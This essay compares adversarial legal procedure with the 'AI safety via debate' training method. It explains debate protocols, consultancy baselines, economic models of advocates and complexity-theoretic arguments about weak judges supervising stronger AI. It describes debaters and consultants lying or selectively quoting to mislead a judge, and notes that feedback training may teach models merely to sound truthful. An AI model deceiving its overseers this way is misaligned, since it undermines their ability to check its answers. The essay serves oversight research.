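# Adversarial legal procedure and AI safety via debate: what each shows about finding truth through opposed advocates

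## What are the adversary system and AI safety via debate?

The adversary system is the legal procedure that courts use in common-law countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom. The parties' advocates gather and present the evidence, and a neutral decision-maker chooses between them. AI safety via debate, or debate for short, is a method for training AI systems that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in a 2018 paper of the same name. Two AI systems argue against each other about a question, a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. Lawyers commonly defend the adversary system as a way of finding out what happened, and proponents of debate hope that the winning answers will tend to be true. However, a court wants to settle one case, while an AI developer wants to shape how a model behaves in every case that follows.

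### A common-law trial

Suppose a supplier raised its prices on 1 March but promised the old prices to every customer who had signed a contract before that day. A buyer claims the old price. The supplier replies that the buyer signed on 3 March, so the case depends on when the buyer signed.

In an adversary system, the parties' lawyers look for evidence of that date, and the court does not. The buyer's lawyer finds the signed copy, which has "26 February" written beside the signature, and takes a statement from an office manager who says she watched the director sign. The supplier's lawyer collects his own material. He can also demand relevant documents from the buyer (a stage called discovery in the United States and disclosure in England), and he obtains an e-mail of 2 March in which the director wrote that he would sign once the lawyers were happy. At the trial, each lawyer calls witnesses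 and puts documents before the court as exhibits. The opposing lawyer may then cross-examine the witnesses, which means questioning them to test or damage their testimony. Under cross-examination, the office manager says that the e-mail concerned a separate maintenance agreement, and the buyer's lawyer produces the earlier message that the director was replying to.

The trial judge decides questions of law, such as whether the jury may see the e-mail or whether a scanned signature counts as signing. The fact-finder decides what happened, which here means the date. The fact-finder is a jury in some cases and the judge in others, and depends heavily on what the advocates present. If neither advocate calls the courier who collected the signed copy, the jury will not hear from him, and the jurors may not contact him themselves.

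Professional rules forbid lawyers to lie to the court or offer evidence they know to be false. Within those limits, a lawyer argues for the client's version of events whatever she thinks of it. She need not volunteer facts that hurt the client's case unless disclosure duties require it.

In an inquisitorial system, the tradition in much of continental Europe, an official with a duty to find the truth investigates the case. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal scholar Keith Findley in describing a neutral magistrate who manages the investigation and both develops and presents the evidence. Such a magistrate could send for the courier's records without waiting for either party to think of them, and would question the office manager in person. This is an ideal type, since real legal systems mix inquisitorial and adversarial procedure,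 and continental courts also leave much of the fact-gathering to the parties in civil suits over contracts.

### The debate protocol

Suppose now that the buyer's whole archive, thousands of pages of contracts and letters, is in the hands of an AI system, and that someone without the time to read it wants to know whether the director signed before 1 March. Irving and colleagues describe the basic game in five steps:

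1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

In the dispute over the signature, debater A answers "yes" and points to the date written on the signed copy. Debater B answers "no" and produces the e-mail of 2 March. A replies that the e-mail is about the maintenance agreement and shows its subject line. B may attack that reply, for instance with another message that ties the e-mail to the supply contract. If the archive holds no such message, B can do little to change the judge's mind, and A should win. Irving and colleagues suggest this instruction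 to the judge: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

The judge in this example never reads the archive. When the source material is too large to show, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of it, on the condition that they cannot falsify what they reveal. In their example of a coin toss, two debaters can argue forever about heads and tails without settling the question if nobody uncovers the coin. Later experiments with written sources meet the condition with verified quotations, which the debate software checks word for word against the source and marks for the judge. The software checks only the wording, so debater B can quote the director's sentence about signing and leave out the subject line, leaving A to supply it.

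The original proposal has one model play both sides, a method called self-play that had earlier produced very strong programs for chess and Go. Because the same network argues for A and for B, neither side has the better advocate. The opponent also improves as the model does, so a debater faces a weak opponent early in training and a harder one as it gets better.

### Why train on the verdict of a weaker judge?

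A court's verdict binds the buyer and the supplier, while the verdict in a debate is a training signal, meaning a judgment or score from which an AI system learns what to do more often. The usual technique is reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the model so that outputs that earned a high reward become more likely. The reward can depend on the judge's confidence. In an example from *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a judge who is 75% confident in A's answer gives debater A a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one. On a scale from −1 to 1, these might be +0.5 and −0.5, which add up to zero, while a judge who was certain of A would give +1 and −1. One verdict changes the model very little, so training repeats the debate over many questions. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues propose training a second model to predict the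 human verdicts and judge most of the debates.

Irving and colleagues note that once the model is trained, it is enough to stop after the second step, when the model has given its answer, and skip the debate. Someone who asks the finished system about the signature would read only "yes, on 26 February". Whatever assurance they have that this is true comes from the training, because a model that lost whenever its opponent exposed a false answer should have learned to give answers that hold up when an opponent challenges them.

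Debate trains AI systems using the verdicts of a judge who knows less than they do, because a better judge may not exist. For some tasks, such as sorting images or picking up a block, a person can show the machine what to do. For others, a person cannot do the task but can still recognize a good result; Irving and colleagues mention a simulated robot doing a backflip. For still other tasks, a person can neither do the work nor reliably judge it. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments, which a reader who does not understand the science cannot usefully correct. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect this difficulty to spread as AI systems match or exceed people on a wide range of tasks, because human feedback then becomes a poor way to steer them.

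Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. Much of the work on it aims to produce training signals, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes. The most common source of such signals is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and a second model learns to imitate the ratings. Michael and colleagues argue that if the raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, this method will train models merely to sound truthful. Debate keeps the human verdict but also gives the judge the objections of an opponent as capable as the system under supervision. Irving and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about idealised players and judges, but say that its success with real people is an empirical question. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward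 Stronger Models* (2026) continues the work on training by examining whether a weaker judge assigns better rewards to a stronger model's answer after a debate than after hearing a single advocate or seeing the answer alone.

A court also wants a fact-finder who knows less than the advocates, but for a different reason. It excuses a juror who witnessed the signing to keep the jury impartial. A court could usually find better-informed people, but the developer of a very capable AI system cannot.

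### Consultancy and the hidden text

Experimenters can test whether an opponent helps the judge by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. The experimenter assigns the consultant the true or the false answer with equal probability. A consultant who has to argue that the director signed in March would quote the e-mail of 2 March and leave out the subject line. The judge can ask what the e-mail was about, but only the consultant is there to answer. The closest court procedure is an *ex parte* hearing, at which the judge hears one party in the absence of the other.

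Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate, designed it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model in ordinary training may drift into misleading people, whereas the consultant is told to do so half the time. To keep the comparison fair, they doubled the consultant's text limit, so that the judge gets as much argument per round from one consultant as from two debaters. Consultancy also resembles the everyday use of AI. A person who questions one chatbot and then decides whether to believe it is in the judge's position, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes, except that the chatbot has not been randomly assigned to lie or tell the truth.

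The experimenter must also make sure that the judge knows less than the debaters. In 2018, systems more capable than people did not exist for most tasks, so Irving and colleagues proposed simulating the gap in ability by giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. Michael and colleagues did this with science-fiction stories. The debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team standing in for future AI experts, read a story of about 27,700 characters on average. The judge saw only a question about it and two possible answers. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be verified quotations, so a full round showed the judge at most about 1.8% of an average story. General knowledge helped little because the stories were fiction. In 91% of the debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

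Experiments with AI judges need more care, because a published story may be in the judge's training data. The judge could then answer correctly without using the debate, and the experiment would measure its memory instead. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses a design that controls for this and for human judges who already know the answer.

Hiding a text from the judge is a convenient but imperfect way to simulate debaters' superior ability. A judge who cannot see the archive would understand the decisive e-mail at once if somebody showed it to her, but a judge given a complete proof in unfamiliar mathematics might still be unable to follow it. Jurors lack only information in the dispute over the signature, but in a patent case they may also lack the training to follow the experts.

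### The counterparts

Irving and colleagues compared debate to legal argument when they first proposed it. They called the analogy useful because experts in court also explain details to judges or juries who have no knowledge of the field, and they thought that knowing when legal arguments reach the truth would help in designing debates. Michael and colleagues discuss litigation and its critics at more length. There has also been interest in borrowing rules for debaters from the law of evidence, which governs what a fact-finder may hear. At least one lawyer has run a debate experiment. In *Arguing for the Truth?*, Mester had Claude 3.5 Sonnet debate Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50 questions before a weaker AI judge, and added closing statements modeled on those in a trial.

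| In a trial | In a debate | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate | Debater | A debater has usually read the source itself, so it acts as advocate and witness at once |
| Client | No counterpart | Nobody instructs the debater, and only its reward depends on the result |
| Fact-finder | Debate judge | Michael and colleagues let the debate judge question the debaters in every round; jurors mostly listen |
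| Exhibit | Verified quotation | Software guarantees the wording, while the parties to a lawsuit can dispute whether an exhibit is genuine |
| Trial judge's rulings | Rules of the protocol | Length limits and quotation checks apply automatically, and no official hears objections |
| Verdict | Verdict as training signal | A court's verdict settles the case; a debate verdict changes how the model answers later questions |

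The supplier's lawyer has to argue for 3 March because that is the supplier's case. Debaters in the 2018 protocol have no client, so neither has to argue for a falsehood. If both believe 26 February is correct, both can say so and compete over who supports it better. Most experiments remove this freedom by assigning one debater the true answer and the other the false one, to test whether the judge can tell them apart. In this respect they are closer to a trial than to the method they are meant to test. In several of Mester's debates on mathematics and physics, however, models dropped the answer they had been told to defend, and some proposed working out the correct one with their opponent. A lawyer who did that in open court without the client's consent would face serious professional discipline.

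## Why might opposed advocates lead a judge to the truth?

Lawyers have a professional duty not to abandon a client's case in open court, and they defend that duty partly by saying it helps the court find the truth. Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, gave the best-known version of this defence. He set it out in a 1958 report that he and John Randall signed as chairmen of a joint conference of the American Bar Association and the Association of American Law Schools, and again in a talk called "The Adversary System". His argument is about how people form beliefs. Economists later added arguments about how incentives affect what self-interested parties reveal and how hard they look for evidence.

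### Fuller's lone investigator

Fuller considers an official who must both investigate a dispute and decide it. The official needs some idea of what the case is about before he can tell relevant testimony from irrelevant. So he soon notices a familiar pattern and gives the case a provisional label. From then on, evidence that fits the label impresses him strongly, and he pays less attention to evidence against it. The label becomes his conclusion without his noticing. Fuller insists that this can happen without laziness or prejudice, because even a conscientious investigator needs a working theory.

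In the dispute over the signature, an official deciding without advocates might start with the director's e-mail of 2 March, which refers to the signing as still to come. Having seen many backdated contracts, he might take this for another, put the office manager's statement down to an employee's loyalty, and overlook the subject line about the maintenance agreement. With two advocates, one has the job of arguing that the contract was not backdated. The 1958 report concluded that adversary presentation "seems the only effective means" of countering the tendency to judge too soon.

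Fuller thought it was too much to ask the official to argue both sides to himself. To find the best case for the buyer, the official would have to take up the buyer's cause with real sympathy. He would then have to do the same for the supplier, return to neutrality, and distrust his own work. On this view, advocates serve the court by being partisan. The encyclopedia entry *Adversary System*, which cites Fuller, also treats partisan advocates as essential to the system, although it notes that a public prosecutor's responsibility to the public limits how partisan he may be.

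The argument has some gaps. Two advocates keep two accounts open, but the truth may be a third that neither wants to suggest. For example, the director may have signed a draft in February and the final text in March. Jurors can also settle early on one account, such as the one they hear in the first opening speech. Psychologists have tested in the laboratory whether a second advocate reduces this tendency.

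Lawyers also argue that a party searches hardest for whatever helps it. The buyer loses money if nobody finds the signed copy, but a salaried official does not. Posner (1999), in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence*, models how much searching is worthwhile. In his simplest version, *x* units of evidence give a probability of *x*/(*x* + 1) that the court decides correctly, and the best amount to collect is √(*S*/*c*) − 1, where *S* is the stakes and *c* the cost of a unit. If a unit costs £400, the best amount is 9 units when £40,000 is at stake and 19 when £160,000 is. Litigants have a reason to respond to the stakes because the money is theirs. But they want to win, and they have no reason to value accuracy when it hurts their case. A party that searches hard will sometimes find documents that help its opponent, so the argument also depends on what happens to those documents.

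### What an interested party will reveal

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied what parties reveal when their information is verifiable, so they can withhold it but not fake it. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed judge may need to hear only one party, while a judge who is neither may still reach the truth by hearing two parties with opposed interests.

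Suppose the buyer also sues over four machines. Each faulty machine cost the buyer £10,000, and the supplier's test log has one page per machine, marked "pass" or "fail". Before seeing any evidence, the judge considers zero, one, two, three and four failures equally likely. Three machines failed, so the correct award is £30,000. The supplier wants to pay as little as possible.

Suppose a sceptical judge hears only the supplier. If he inferred nothing from silence, he would award the average, £20,000. Suppliers with good logs would then show them, so those who stayed silent would be worse than average, and the judge would have to change what he infers from silence.

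| What the judge takes silence to mean | Award after silence | Suppliers who now gain by showing the log |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of failures | £20,000 | Those with 0 or 1 failure |
| 2, 3 or 4 failures | £30,000 | Also those with 2 |
| 3 or 4 failures | £35,000 | Also those with 3 |
| 4 failures | £40,000 | No others |

The judge ends up treating silence as an admission that all four machines failed. The supplier with three failures therefore does better to show the log and pay £30,000. Showing only the page for the machine that passed would not help him, because the judge would assume that the three missing pages record failures. This reasoning goes back at least to Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

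This judge has to know that the log exists, that the supplier has it, how many pages it should contain and which outcome would benefit the supplier. Suppose instead that half of all suppliers in this position have really lost their logs, and that he cannot tell which. Suppliers with three or four failures can then stay silent and be mistaken for honest ones who have no log to show. The average liability of all the silent suppliers is about £24,300, so the judge awards that, and the supplier in the example saves £5,700 by staying silent. A judge in a consultancy experiment has a similar difficulty. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, consultants could quote only a small part of the story in each turn, so the judge could not treat everything they left out as an admission.

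A naive judge treats whatever pages he sees as a random draw from the log. Suppose the supplier is the only advocate and shows him the one page marked "pass". The chance that a random page is a pass falls from 100% if no machine failed to 75% if one failed, and so on to zero if all four failed. Weighting the five possibilities by these chances, the judge expects one failure and awards £10,000. He would have awarded £20,000 if the supplier had shown him nothing, so the genuine page left him further from the truth than no page would have.

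A buyer who is also in the room with a copy of the log will show the judge the three pages that the supplier left out. The judge then has all four pages, counts three failures and awards £30,000, without having to guess what either party is hiding. If only one machine had failed, the supplier would have shown the three passes and the buyer the failure, so the judge would again have seen the whole log. This works because any mistaken impression would cost one of the parties money, and that party has the evidence to correct it.

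Milgrom and Roberts show that this result holds only if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Competition alone is generally not enough for an unsophisticated judge. If both witnesses wanted a low award, the judge here would still see only the same single page. The buyer's access to a copy matters as much as the buyer's motive, and discovery in a lawsuit exists partly to provide such access. AI debaters who have both read the hidden text meet this requirement better than many litigants do, and verified quotations come close to evidence that nobody can fake.

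### Paying two advocates to search

In the example, the log already existed and both parties had it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) consider who should search for evidence, and whether it costs less to pay one investigator to look for evidence on both sides or two advocates to look for evidence on one side each.

An example with invented figures shows their mechanism. Searching for evidence that favours the buyer costs £1,000 and succeeds with probability 0.4, and the same is true of searching for evidence that favours the supplier. If only one search succeeds, the decision favours that side. If both succeed, the evidence cancels out and the decision-maker leaves things as they are, as he does if neither succeeds. He cannot observe how hard anyone searched, so he can tie pay only to the decision.

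Suppose the judge offers a lone investigator a bonus whenever the evidence changes the status quo. She earns it 40% of the time with one search and 48% with both, because the second find may undo the first. The second search takes £1,000 of effort and adds only eight percentage points to her chance, so the bonus must be £12,500 to make it worthwhile. The judge then pays £6,000 on average for £2,000 of work. An advocate earns a bonus only when her own side wins. Searching raises her chance of that from zero to 24%, since she must find something and her opponent must not. A bonus of about £4,170 is enough for her, and the two advocates together cost £2,000 on average. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus for changing the status quo would persuade the lone investigator to make the second one.

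Like Fuller's official, this investigator stops too early, but she does so because of how she is paid, and she may see the case clearly. The result depends on tying pay to the decision. If the decision-maker could instead pay for each useful document, whichever side it helped, the investigator would have a reason to look for both kinds. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper, allows contracts that depend on the information provided, and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. Officials rarely earn bonuses that depend on the decision, though an investigator's reputation may depend on whether her cases lead to action. An AI debater's reward depends on the verdict, so it fits the model more closely than a magistrate's salary does.

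In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), Hyun Song Shin argued that the adversarial procedure can be superior even when the parties are on average no better informed than an arbitrator who has investigated for himself. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule that says which side loses if the matter is left unproved.

Suppose two findings are equally likely. An arbitrator who investigates alone finds proof half the time and otherwise guesses, so he is right 75% of the time. In an adversarial hearing, suppose the buyer could prove a true claim 70% of the time and the supplier 30%, which averages to the same 50%. If nobody produces proof, the arbitrator finds against the buyer, because a buyer with a true claim would probably have proved it. He errs only when the buyer is right but has no proof, which happens in 15% of cases, so he is right 85% of the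 time. If each party could prove a true claim half the time, he would be right 75% of the time, the same as when investigating alone. If he mistakenly found against the supplier when nobody had proof, he would be right only 65% of the time, which is worse than investigating alone. Shin's arbitrator therefore needs some of the same knowledge as the sceptical judge, because he has to know which party was more likely to have proof of a true claim.

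### Forged, missing and unwanted evidence

Parties in real cases sometimes fake evidence, or at least stretch it. Emons and Fluet model this in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*. Party A wants an arbiter to set a number, such as a sum of damages, as high as possible, and party B wants it low. Both know the true figure. Giving evidence costs a fixed amount *c*, and misstating the figure by *d* costs a further *d*²/2, for example because an expert charges more the further he departs from the facts.

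In this model, a small lie costs almost nothing, while each extra unit of exaggeration would earn a full unit of money if the arbiter gave it full weight. Party A, heard alone, therefore overstates the figure by 1, beyond which lying costs more than it earns. The arbiter expects this, subtracts 1 and reaches the truth. A still exaggerates, because the arbiter would subtract 1 from an honest report too, and A would lose by it. When the arbiter hears both parties, he averages their claims. Each party then has only half the influence, so A overstates by 0.5 and B understates by 0.5. The total cost is *c* + 0.5 with one party and 2*c* + 0.25 with two, so two parties are cheaper if *c* is below 0.25.

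The decision is accurate either way, and the harm from forgery is the money wasted on it. The economist Gordon Tullock had objected that adversarial systems are inferior because both sides pay to mislead the court. Emons and Fluet answer that whether they are inferior depends on the fixed cost. If B can see A's claim before replying, there is an equilibrium in which neither lies, because B would answer an exaggeration with one of its own. But there is still an equilibrium in which both exaggerate, and the model does not determine which one the parties will choose.

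This assumes that the judge knows exactly how hard it is for each party to lie. Suppose lying is only half as hard for A as the judge believes. Heard alone, A overstates by 2, the judge subtracts 1, and the decision is wrong by 1. With B present, A overstates by 1 and B understates by 0.5, so the average is wrong by only 0.25. An opponent still reduces the error when the judge misjudges how easily a party can lie, but does not eliminate it. Evidence that a party could fake may also be informative for another reason. In Sanchirico's model, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, how hard evidence is to produce depends on how the party really behaved, much as a false alibi usually takes more work than a true one.

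*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a jury that has a prior bias and treats the evidence it sees as a random sample, even though the parties select that evidence and must pay to produce it. The jury still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

Suppose, leaving the bias aside, that 75% of a large batch of machines are faulty. The buyer's expert tests machines and reports only failures, while the supplier's expert reports only passes. If tests cost both sides the same and each has the same sum at stake, both do best by running the same number of tests, say 120 each. The buyer then reports 90 failures and the supplier 30 passes. The jury mistakes these 120 results for an ordinary sample and concludes that 75% of the machines are faulty. The experts' selective reporting cancels out because failures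 are easier to find when more machines are faulty.

The two sides' biases cancel only if the sides have equal means. If each test costs the supplier three times as much, he can run 40 tests for what the buyer spends on 120. He then reports 10 passes and the buyer reports 90 failures, so the jury believes that 90% of the machines are faulty. If he reports nothing, it sees only failures. Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey find in *Information Gatekeepers* that competition can widen such a gap, because as information becomes more expensive for one side, that side collects less and the other collects more. A court can restore some balance through legal aid or by ordering one party to hand over its test results. Self-play gives both debaters the same ability, but one answer may still be harder to support in a short statement.

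Both sides may also want to hide the same fact. Suppose the courier's records would settle when the director signed, but would also show that both firms had been evading import duty. Neither lawyer would ask for the records, but an investigating magistrate could. The parties' interests are opposed on the price but shared on the duty, so Milgrom and Roberts's condition fails for the records the judge needs. A zero-sum reward is meant to rule out shared interests between debaters, but it can do so only if they want nothing else. According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, an additional informant can also leave a decision-maker worse off when disclosing verifiable information is costly, since under some conditions each informant reveals less when the other reveals more.

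Even after all the evidence has been presented, the fact-finder has to choose between two explanations of it. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, examine this stage separately. If the court could always tell which explanation was more likely, both parties would offer the most likely one, because an opponent could beat any other with a slightly more likely explanation that also served the opponent's side better. Similarly, Irving and colleagues' protocol lets both debaters give the same answer. Courtroom lawyers do not converge like this, and Froeb and colleagues attribute the difference to the court's errors.

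In their model the plaintiff wins with probability *L*ₚ^λ / (*L*ₚ^λ + *L*ᴅ^λ), where *L*ₚ and *L*ᴅ are the likelihoods of the plaintiff's and the defendant's explanations given the evidence, and λ measures how well the court can tell likelihoods apart. If the defendant's explanation is four times as likely as the plaintiff's, the plaintiff wins about 6% of the time at λ = 2, 20% at λ = 1, 33% at λ = 0.5 and 50% at λ = 0. Because the less likely explanation can still win, a party can gain by asking for more than the evidence supports and accepting a lower chance of getting it. Both sides do this, but not always equally, and the resulting bias favours the party with the less likely and more extreme account. The bias shrinks as the evidence grows or the court improves. A debater earns the same for winning with a modest falsehood as with an extreme one, so the temptation to exaggerate is weaker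 in debate, but the judge can still make errors.

### Jerome Frank and Marvin Frankel

Two American federal judges made the classic case against relying on advocates for the truth. Jerome Frank, who sat on an appeals court, contrasted a "fight" theory of trials with a "truth" theory in *Courts on Trial* (1949). He granted that it made sense to have each side argued by someone who wanted it to win. But he objected that lawyers coach their own witnesses to hide weaknesses, make honest but nervous witnesses look like liars, and withhold what the other side has not found. He likened this to throwing pepper in a surgeon's eyes during an operation. He also thought that a party without money for investigators could lose a good case, and he wanted the government to take some responsibility for gathering evidence.

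The best reply to Frank is to accept much of his description and ask what would replace the system. Posner calls the system "radically imperfect" by a Utopian standard, but doubts that the continental alternative does better. He thinks the American system looks worse partly because it invites so much public scrutiny. The opposing lawyer can also repair some of the damage, for instance by letting a flustered witness explain herself after cross-examination.

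This reply answers the charge that advocates are one-sided better than the charge that they confuse the judge. The disclosure models show how an opponent supplies what a party leaves out, but no party in them tries to make the judge worse at judging. In the model of Froeb and colleagues, a lawyer who confuses the court lowers λ, and lowering it from 1 to 0.5 in the example raises the weaker side's chance of winning from 20% to 33%. The stronger side has good reason to clear up the confusion, but doing so takes time and skill, and the attempt may confuse the court further.

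Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, took the argument further in *The Search for Truth: An Umpireal View* (1975), which Posner cites as a classic statement of the critical view. Frankel wrote that an advocate's task is to win, so truth emerges only as a by-product, if at all, and a good advocate with a bad case tries to keep it from emerging. The judge can do little about this, because she knows almost nothing of the evidence when the trial begins and may do harm if she intervenes. He observed that people investigating facts in other fields, such as history and medicine, do not hire opposed advocates to do it. He proposed that lawyers be required to disclose important facts even when these hurt the client, with exceptions such as legal privilege.

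Historians do argue with one another, and unlike a court they can leave a question open. The more serious reply is that a client who knows the lawyer must disclose harmful facts will stop telling the lawyer about them, so the court won't learn them either. Monroe Freedman, a scholar of legal ethics, made this argument against Frankel's proposal. In a later article, *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, he also argued that the American system is much more than a way of resolving disputes, because it consists of basic rights that protect individual dignity.

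Freedman's appeal to rights may justify a criminal trial that sometimes misses the truth, but it does not help a developer who wants debate to produce true answers. The argument about confidences is also hard to apply to AI debate, because a debater that has read the whole archive has no client who might stop talking to it. Frankel's proposed duty would therefore lack its main drawback. The developer would still need to notice when a debater ignored the duty, and would depend largely on the other debater to point this out.

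## Why might honesty win an AI debate?

A developer who relies on one debater to expose the other's lies assumes that this is easy enough to do. The central claim of Irving and colleagues' proposal is that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this holds in practice, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can once each is playing its best strategy against the other (a Nash equilibrium). They also hope that ordinary training can bring a model close to this equilibrium.

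### Find, show, recognise

To refute a lie, the opponent has to find the flaw and show it to the judge, and the judge has to recognise it as a flaw. In the dispute over the signature, debater A must find the subject line of the 2 March e-mail among thousands of pages and show it within the word limit. The judge must then see that an e-mail about another agreement is no evidence about this one.

Each of these can fail while the other two succeed. The archive may be too large for A to search. The refutation may depend on forty letters when A has room to quote two. The judge may see the subject line and dismiss it as a technicality.

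A refutation can also be false, so the judge should not stop at the first convincing one. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday, where Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller might have felt sure after any of these statements. The debate should end only when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind. Such a debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between professionals is evidence of who plays better.

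A judge can sometimes recognise a flaw without understanding the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow down to whether one statement about "functors" follows from three others. A judge who has never heard of functors may still see that it follows. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and ask whether real people can check such steps reliably.

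### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues support their claim with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, and the problems this program can settle depend on who helps it. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question of length 100, a program whose steps grow as the square of the length takes 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2 to the power of the length needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰, far too many for any computer.

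| Who argues | What the judge can settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | P: questions the judge can answer alone | Do these 100 invoices add up to £10,000? |
| One advocate | NP: questions where a "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check | Do some of these invoices add up to exactly £10,000? |
| Two debaters taking many turns | PSPACE: questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win in Go within a set number of turns? |

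A judge cannot try all 2¹⁰⁰ selections from 100 invoices to find one that adds up to a given total. If an advocate names the right invoices, the judge only has to add them up. If no selection matches the total, an advocate who says so may have no proof that short.

In the Go example, the first player can force a win if they have an opening move after which they can answer every possible reply, turn after turn, and end up winning. A debate has the same structure, with Alice choosing statements to make the judge say "yes" and Bob choosing statements to make the judge say "no". Mathematicians had already shown that every question in PSPACE can take this form, with a final check that a polynomial-time judge can carry out. Alice can therefore force a win exactly when the true answer is "yes". For Go, the debaters can play out the game, and a novice can check that the moves are legal and count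 the score.

The theorem states that for every problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that perfect play leads to the right answer. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than P or NP, although nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical AI systems to solve every such problem. They take it to suggest that the judge's weakness need not limit what debate can achieve. However, the theorem relies on a judge designed for the problem, and developers cannot design human judges in this way.

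### A false total in a ledger

Suppose a ledger has 1,024 entries that add up to £500,000, and Alice claims that the total is £501,000. The judge can add two numbers and compare one entry with its invoice, but has no time to add up the ledger. Alice must therefore state a total for each half of the ledger, and the judge checks that the two totals add up to her claim. Since her claim is wrong, her total for at least one half must be wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong total, Alice splits it again, and they continue until one entry is left.

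| Halving | Entries in dispute | Alice's totals for the halves | True totals | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 to 1,024 | £240,000 and £261,000 | £240,000 and £260,000 | Second half |
| 2nd | 513 to 1,024 | £131,000 and £130,000 | £130,000 and £130,000 | First half |
| 10th | 701 and 702 | £650 and £1,500 | £650 and £500 | Entry 702 |

The judge opens the invoice for entry 702, sees £500 instead of £1,500, and declares Bob the winner. The judge has done ten additions, one per halving, and checked one invoice. A ledger of about a million entries would take twenty halvings. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes below 2ⁿ. After *n* halvings, the judge only has to test whether a single number is prime.

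Alice gains nothing by spreading the lie across all the entries. If she overstates each one by about 98p, both halves are wrong at every step and Bob can pick either. The judge will still notice a 98p difference when comparing two figures, but might miss an error that small when deciding whether an expense was reasonable. Bob cannot win by lying either. If Alice's total is right, she can give true totals at every step, and any entry he leads the judge to will match its invoice.

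The method depends on Alice committing to subtotals. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) studies a simpler game in which arguments can only reveal individual features of the world and the judge can verify one feature per debate. If Alice and Bob could only reveal single entries, a short debate would show the judge only a few of the 1,024 entries, which would not be enough to determine the total.

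Bob can show the flaw here by saying "first" or "second" ten times, and the judge needs only simple arithmetic to recognise it. Finding the flaw is harder, because Bob has to know which half is wrong each time. If the lie was in a single entry and he guessed, he would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. To know which half is wrong, he has to add up the ledger himself. A computer can do that in an instant, but counting the primes below 2²⁰⁰ would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps even with the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite. The theorem covers such problems only because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

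### What honesty costs the debater

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption for the honest debater. Its protocols are "doubly efficient" because they save both the honest debater's computing time and the judge's effort. If solving a task takes *T* steps, the honest debater in the basic protocols needs at most about *T* log *T* steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. For a task of a million steps, the logarithm (to base 2) is about 20, so the honest debater needs roughly 20 times as many steps as solving the task takes, ignoring constant factors. The number of questions a human must answer does not grow with the length of the task.

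In one debate protocol, debater A writes out every step, B names a step it considers mistaken, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol uses cross-examination, which here means questioning separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. This makes it harder for a dishonest debater to keep its answers consistent.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as a black box. A developer can ask a person whether a contract clause is fair, but cannot write down the exact rule she uses to decide. Earlier theorems had shown how one untrusted "prover" could convince a weak judge of any true answer in PSPACE, but they require an exact definition of the task and fail when it involves a black box. Competition between two provers makes efficient checking possible again, which is a reason to use two debaters. An opponent is not always necessary, though. Li, Xun and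 colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, report that Chen, Kalai and Xi have since found single-prover methods for some tasks of this kind, such as those whose result does not change when a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong.

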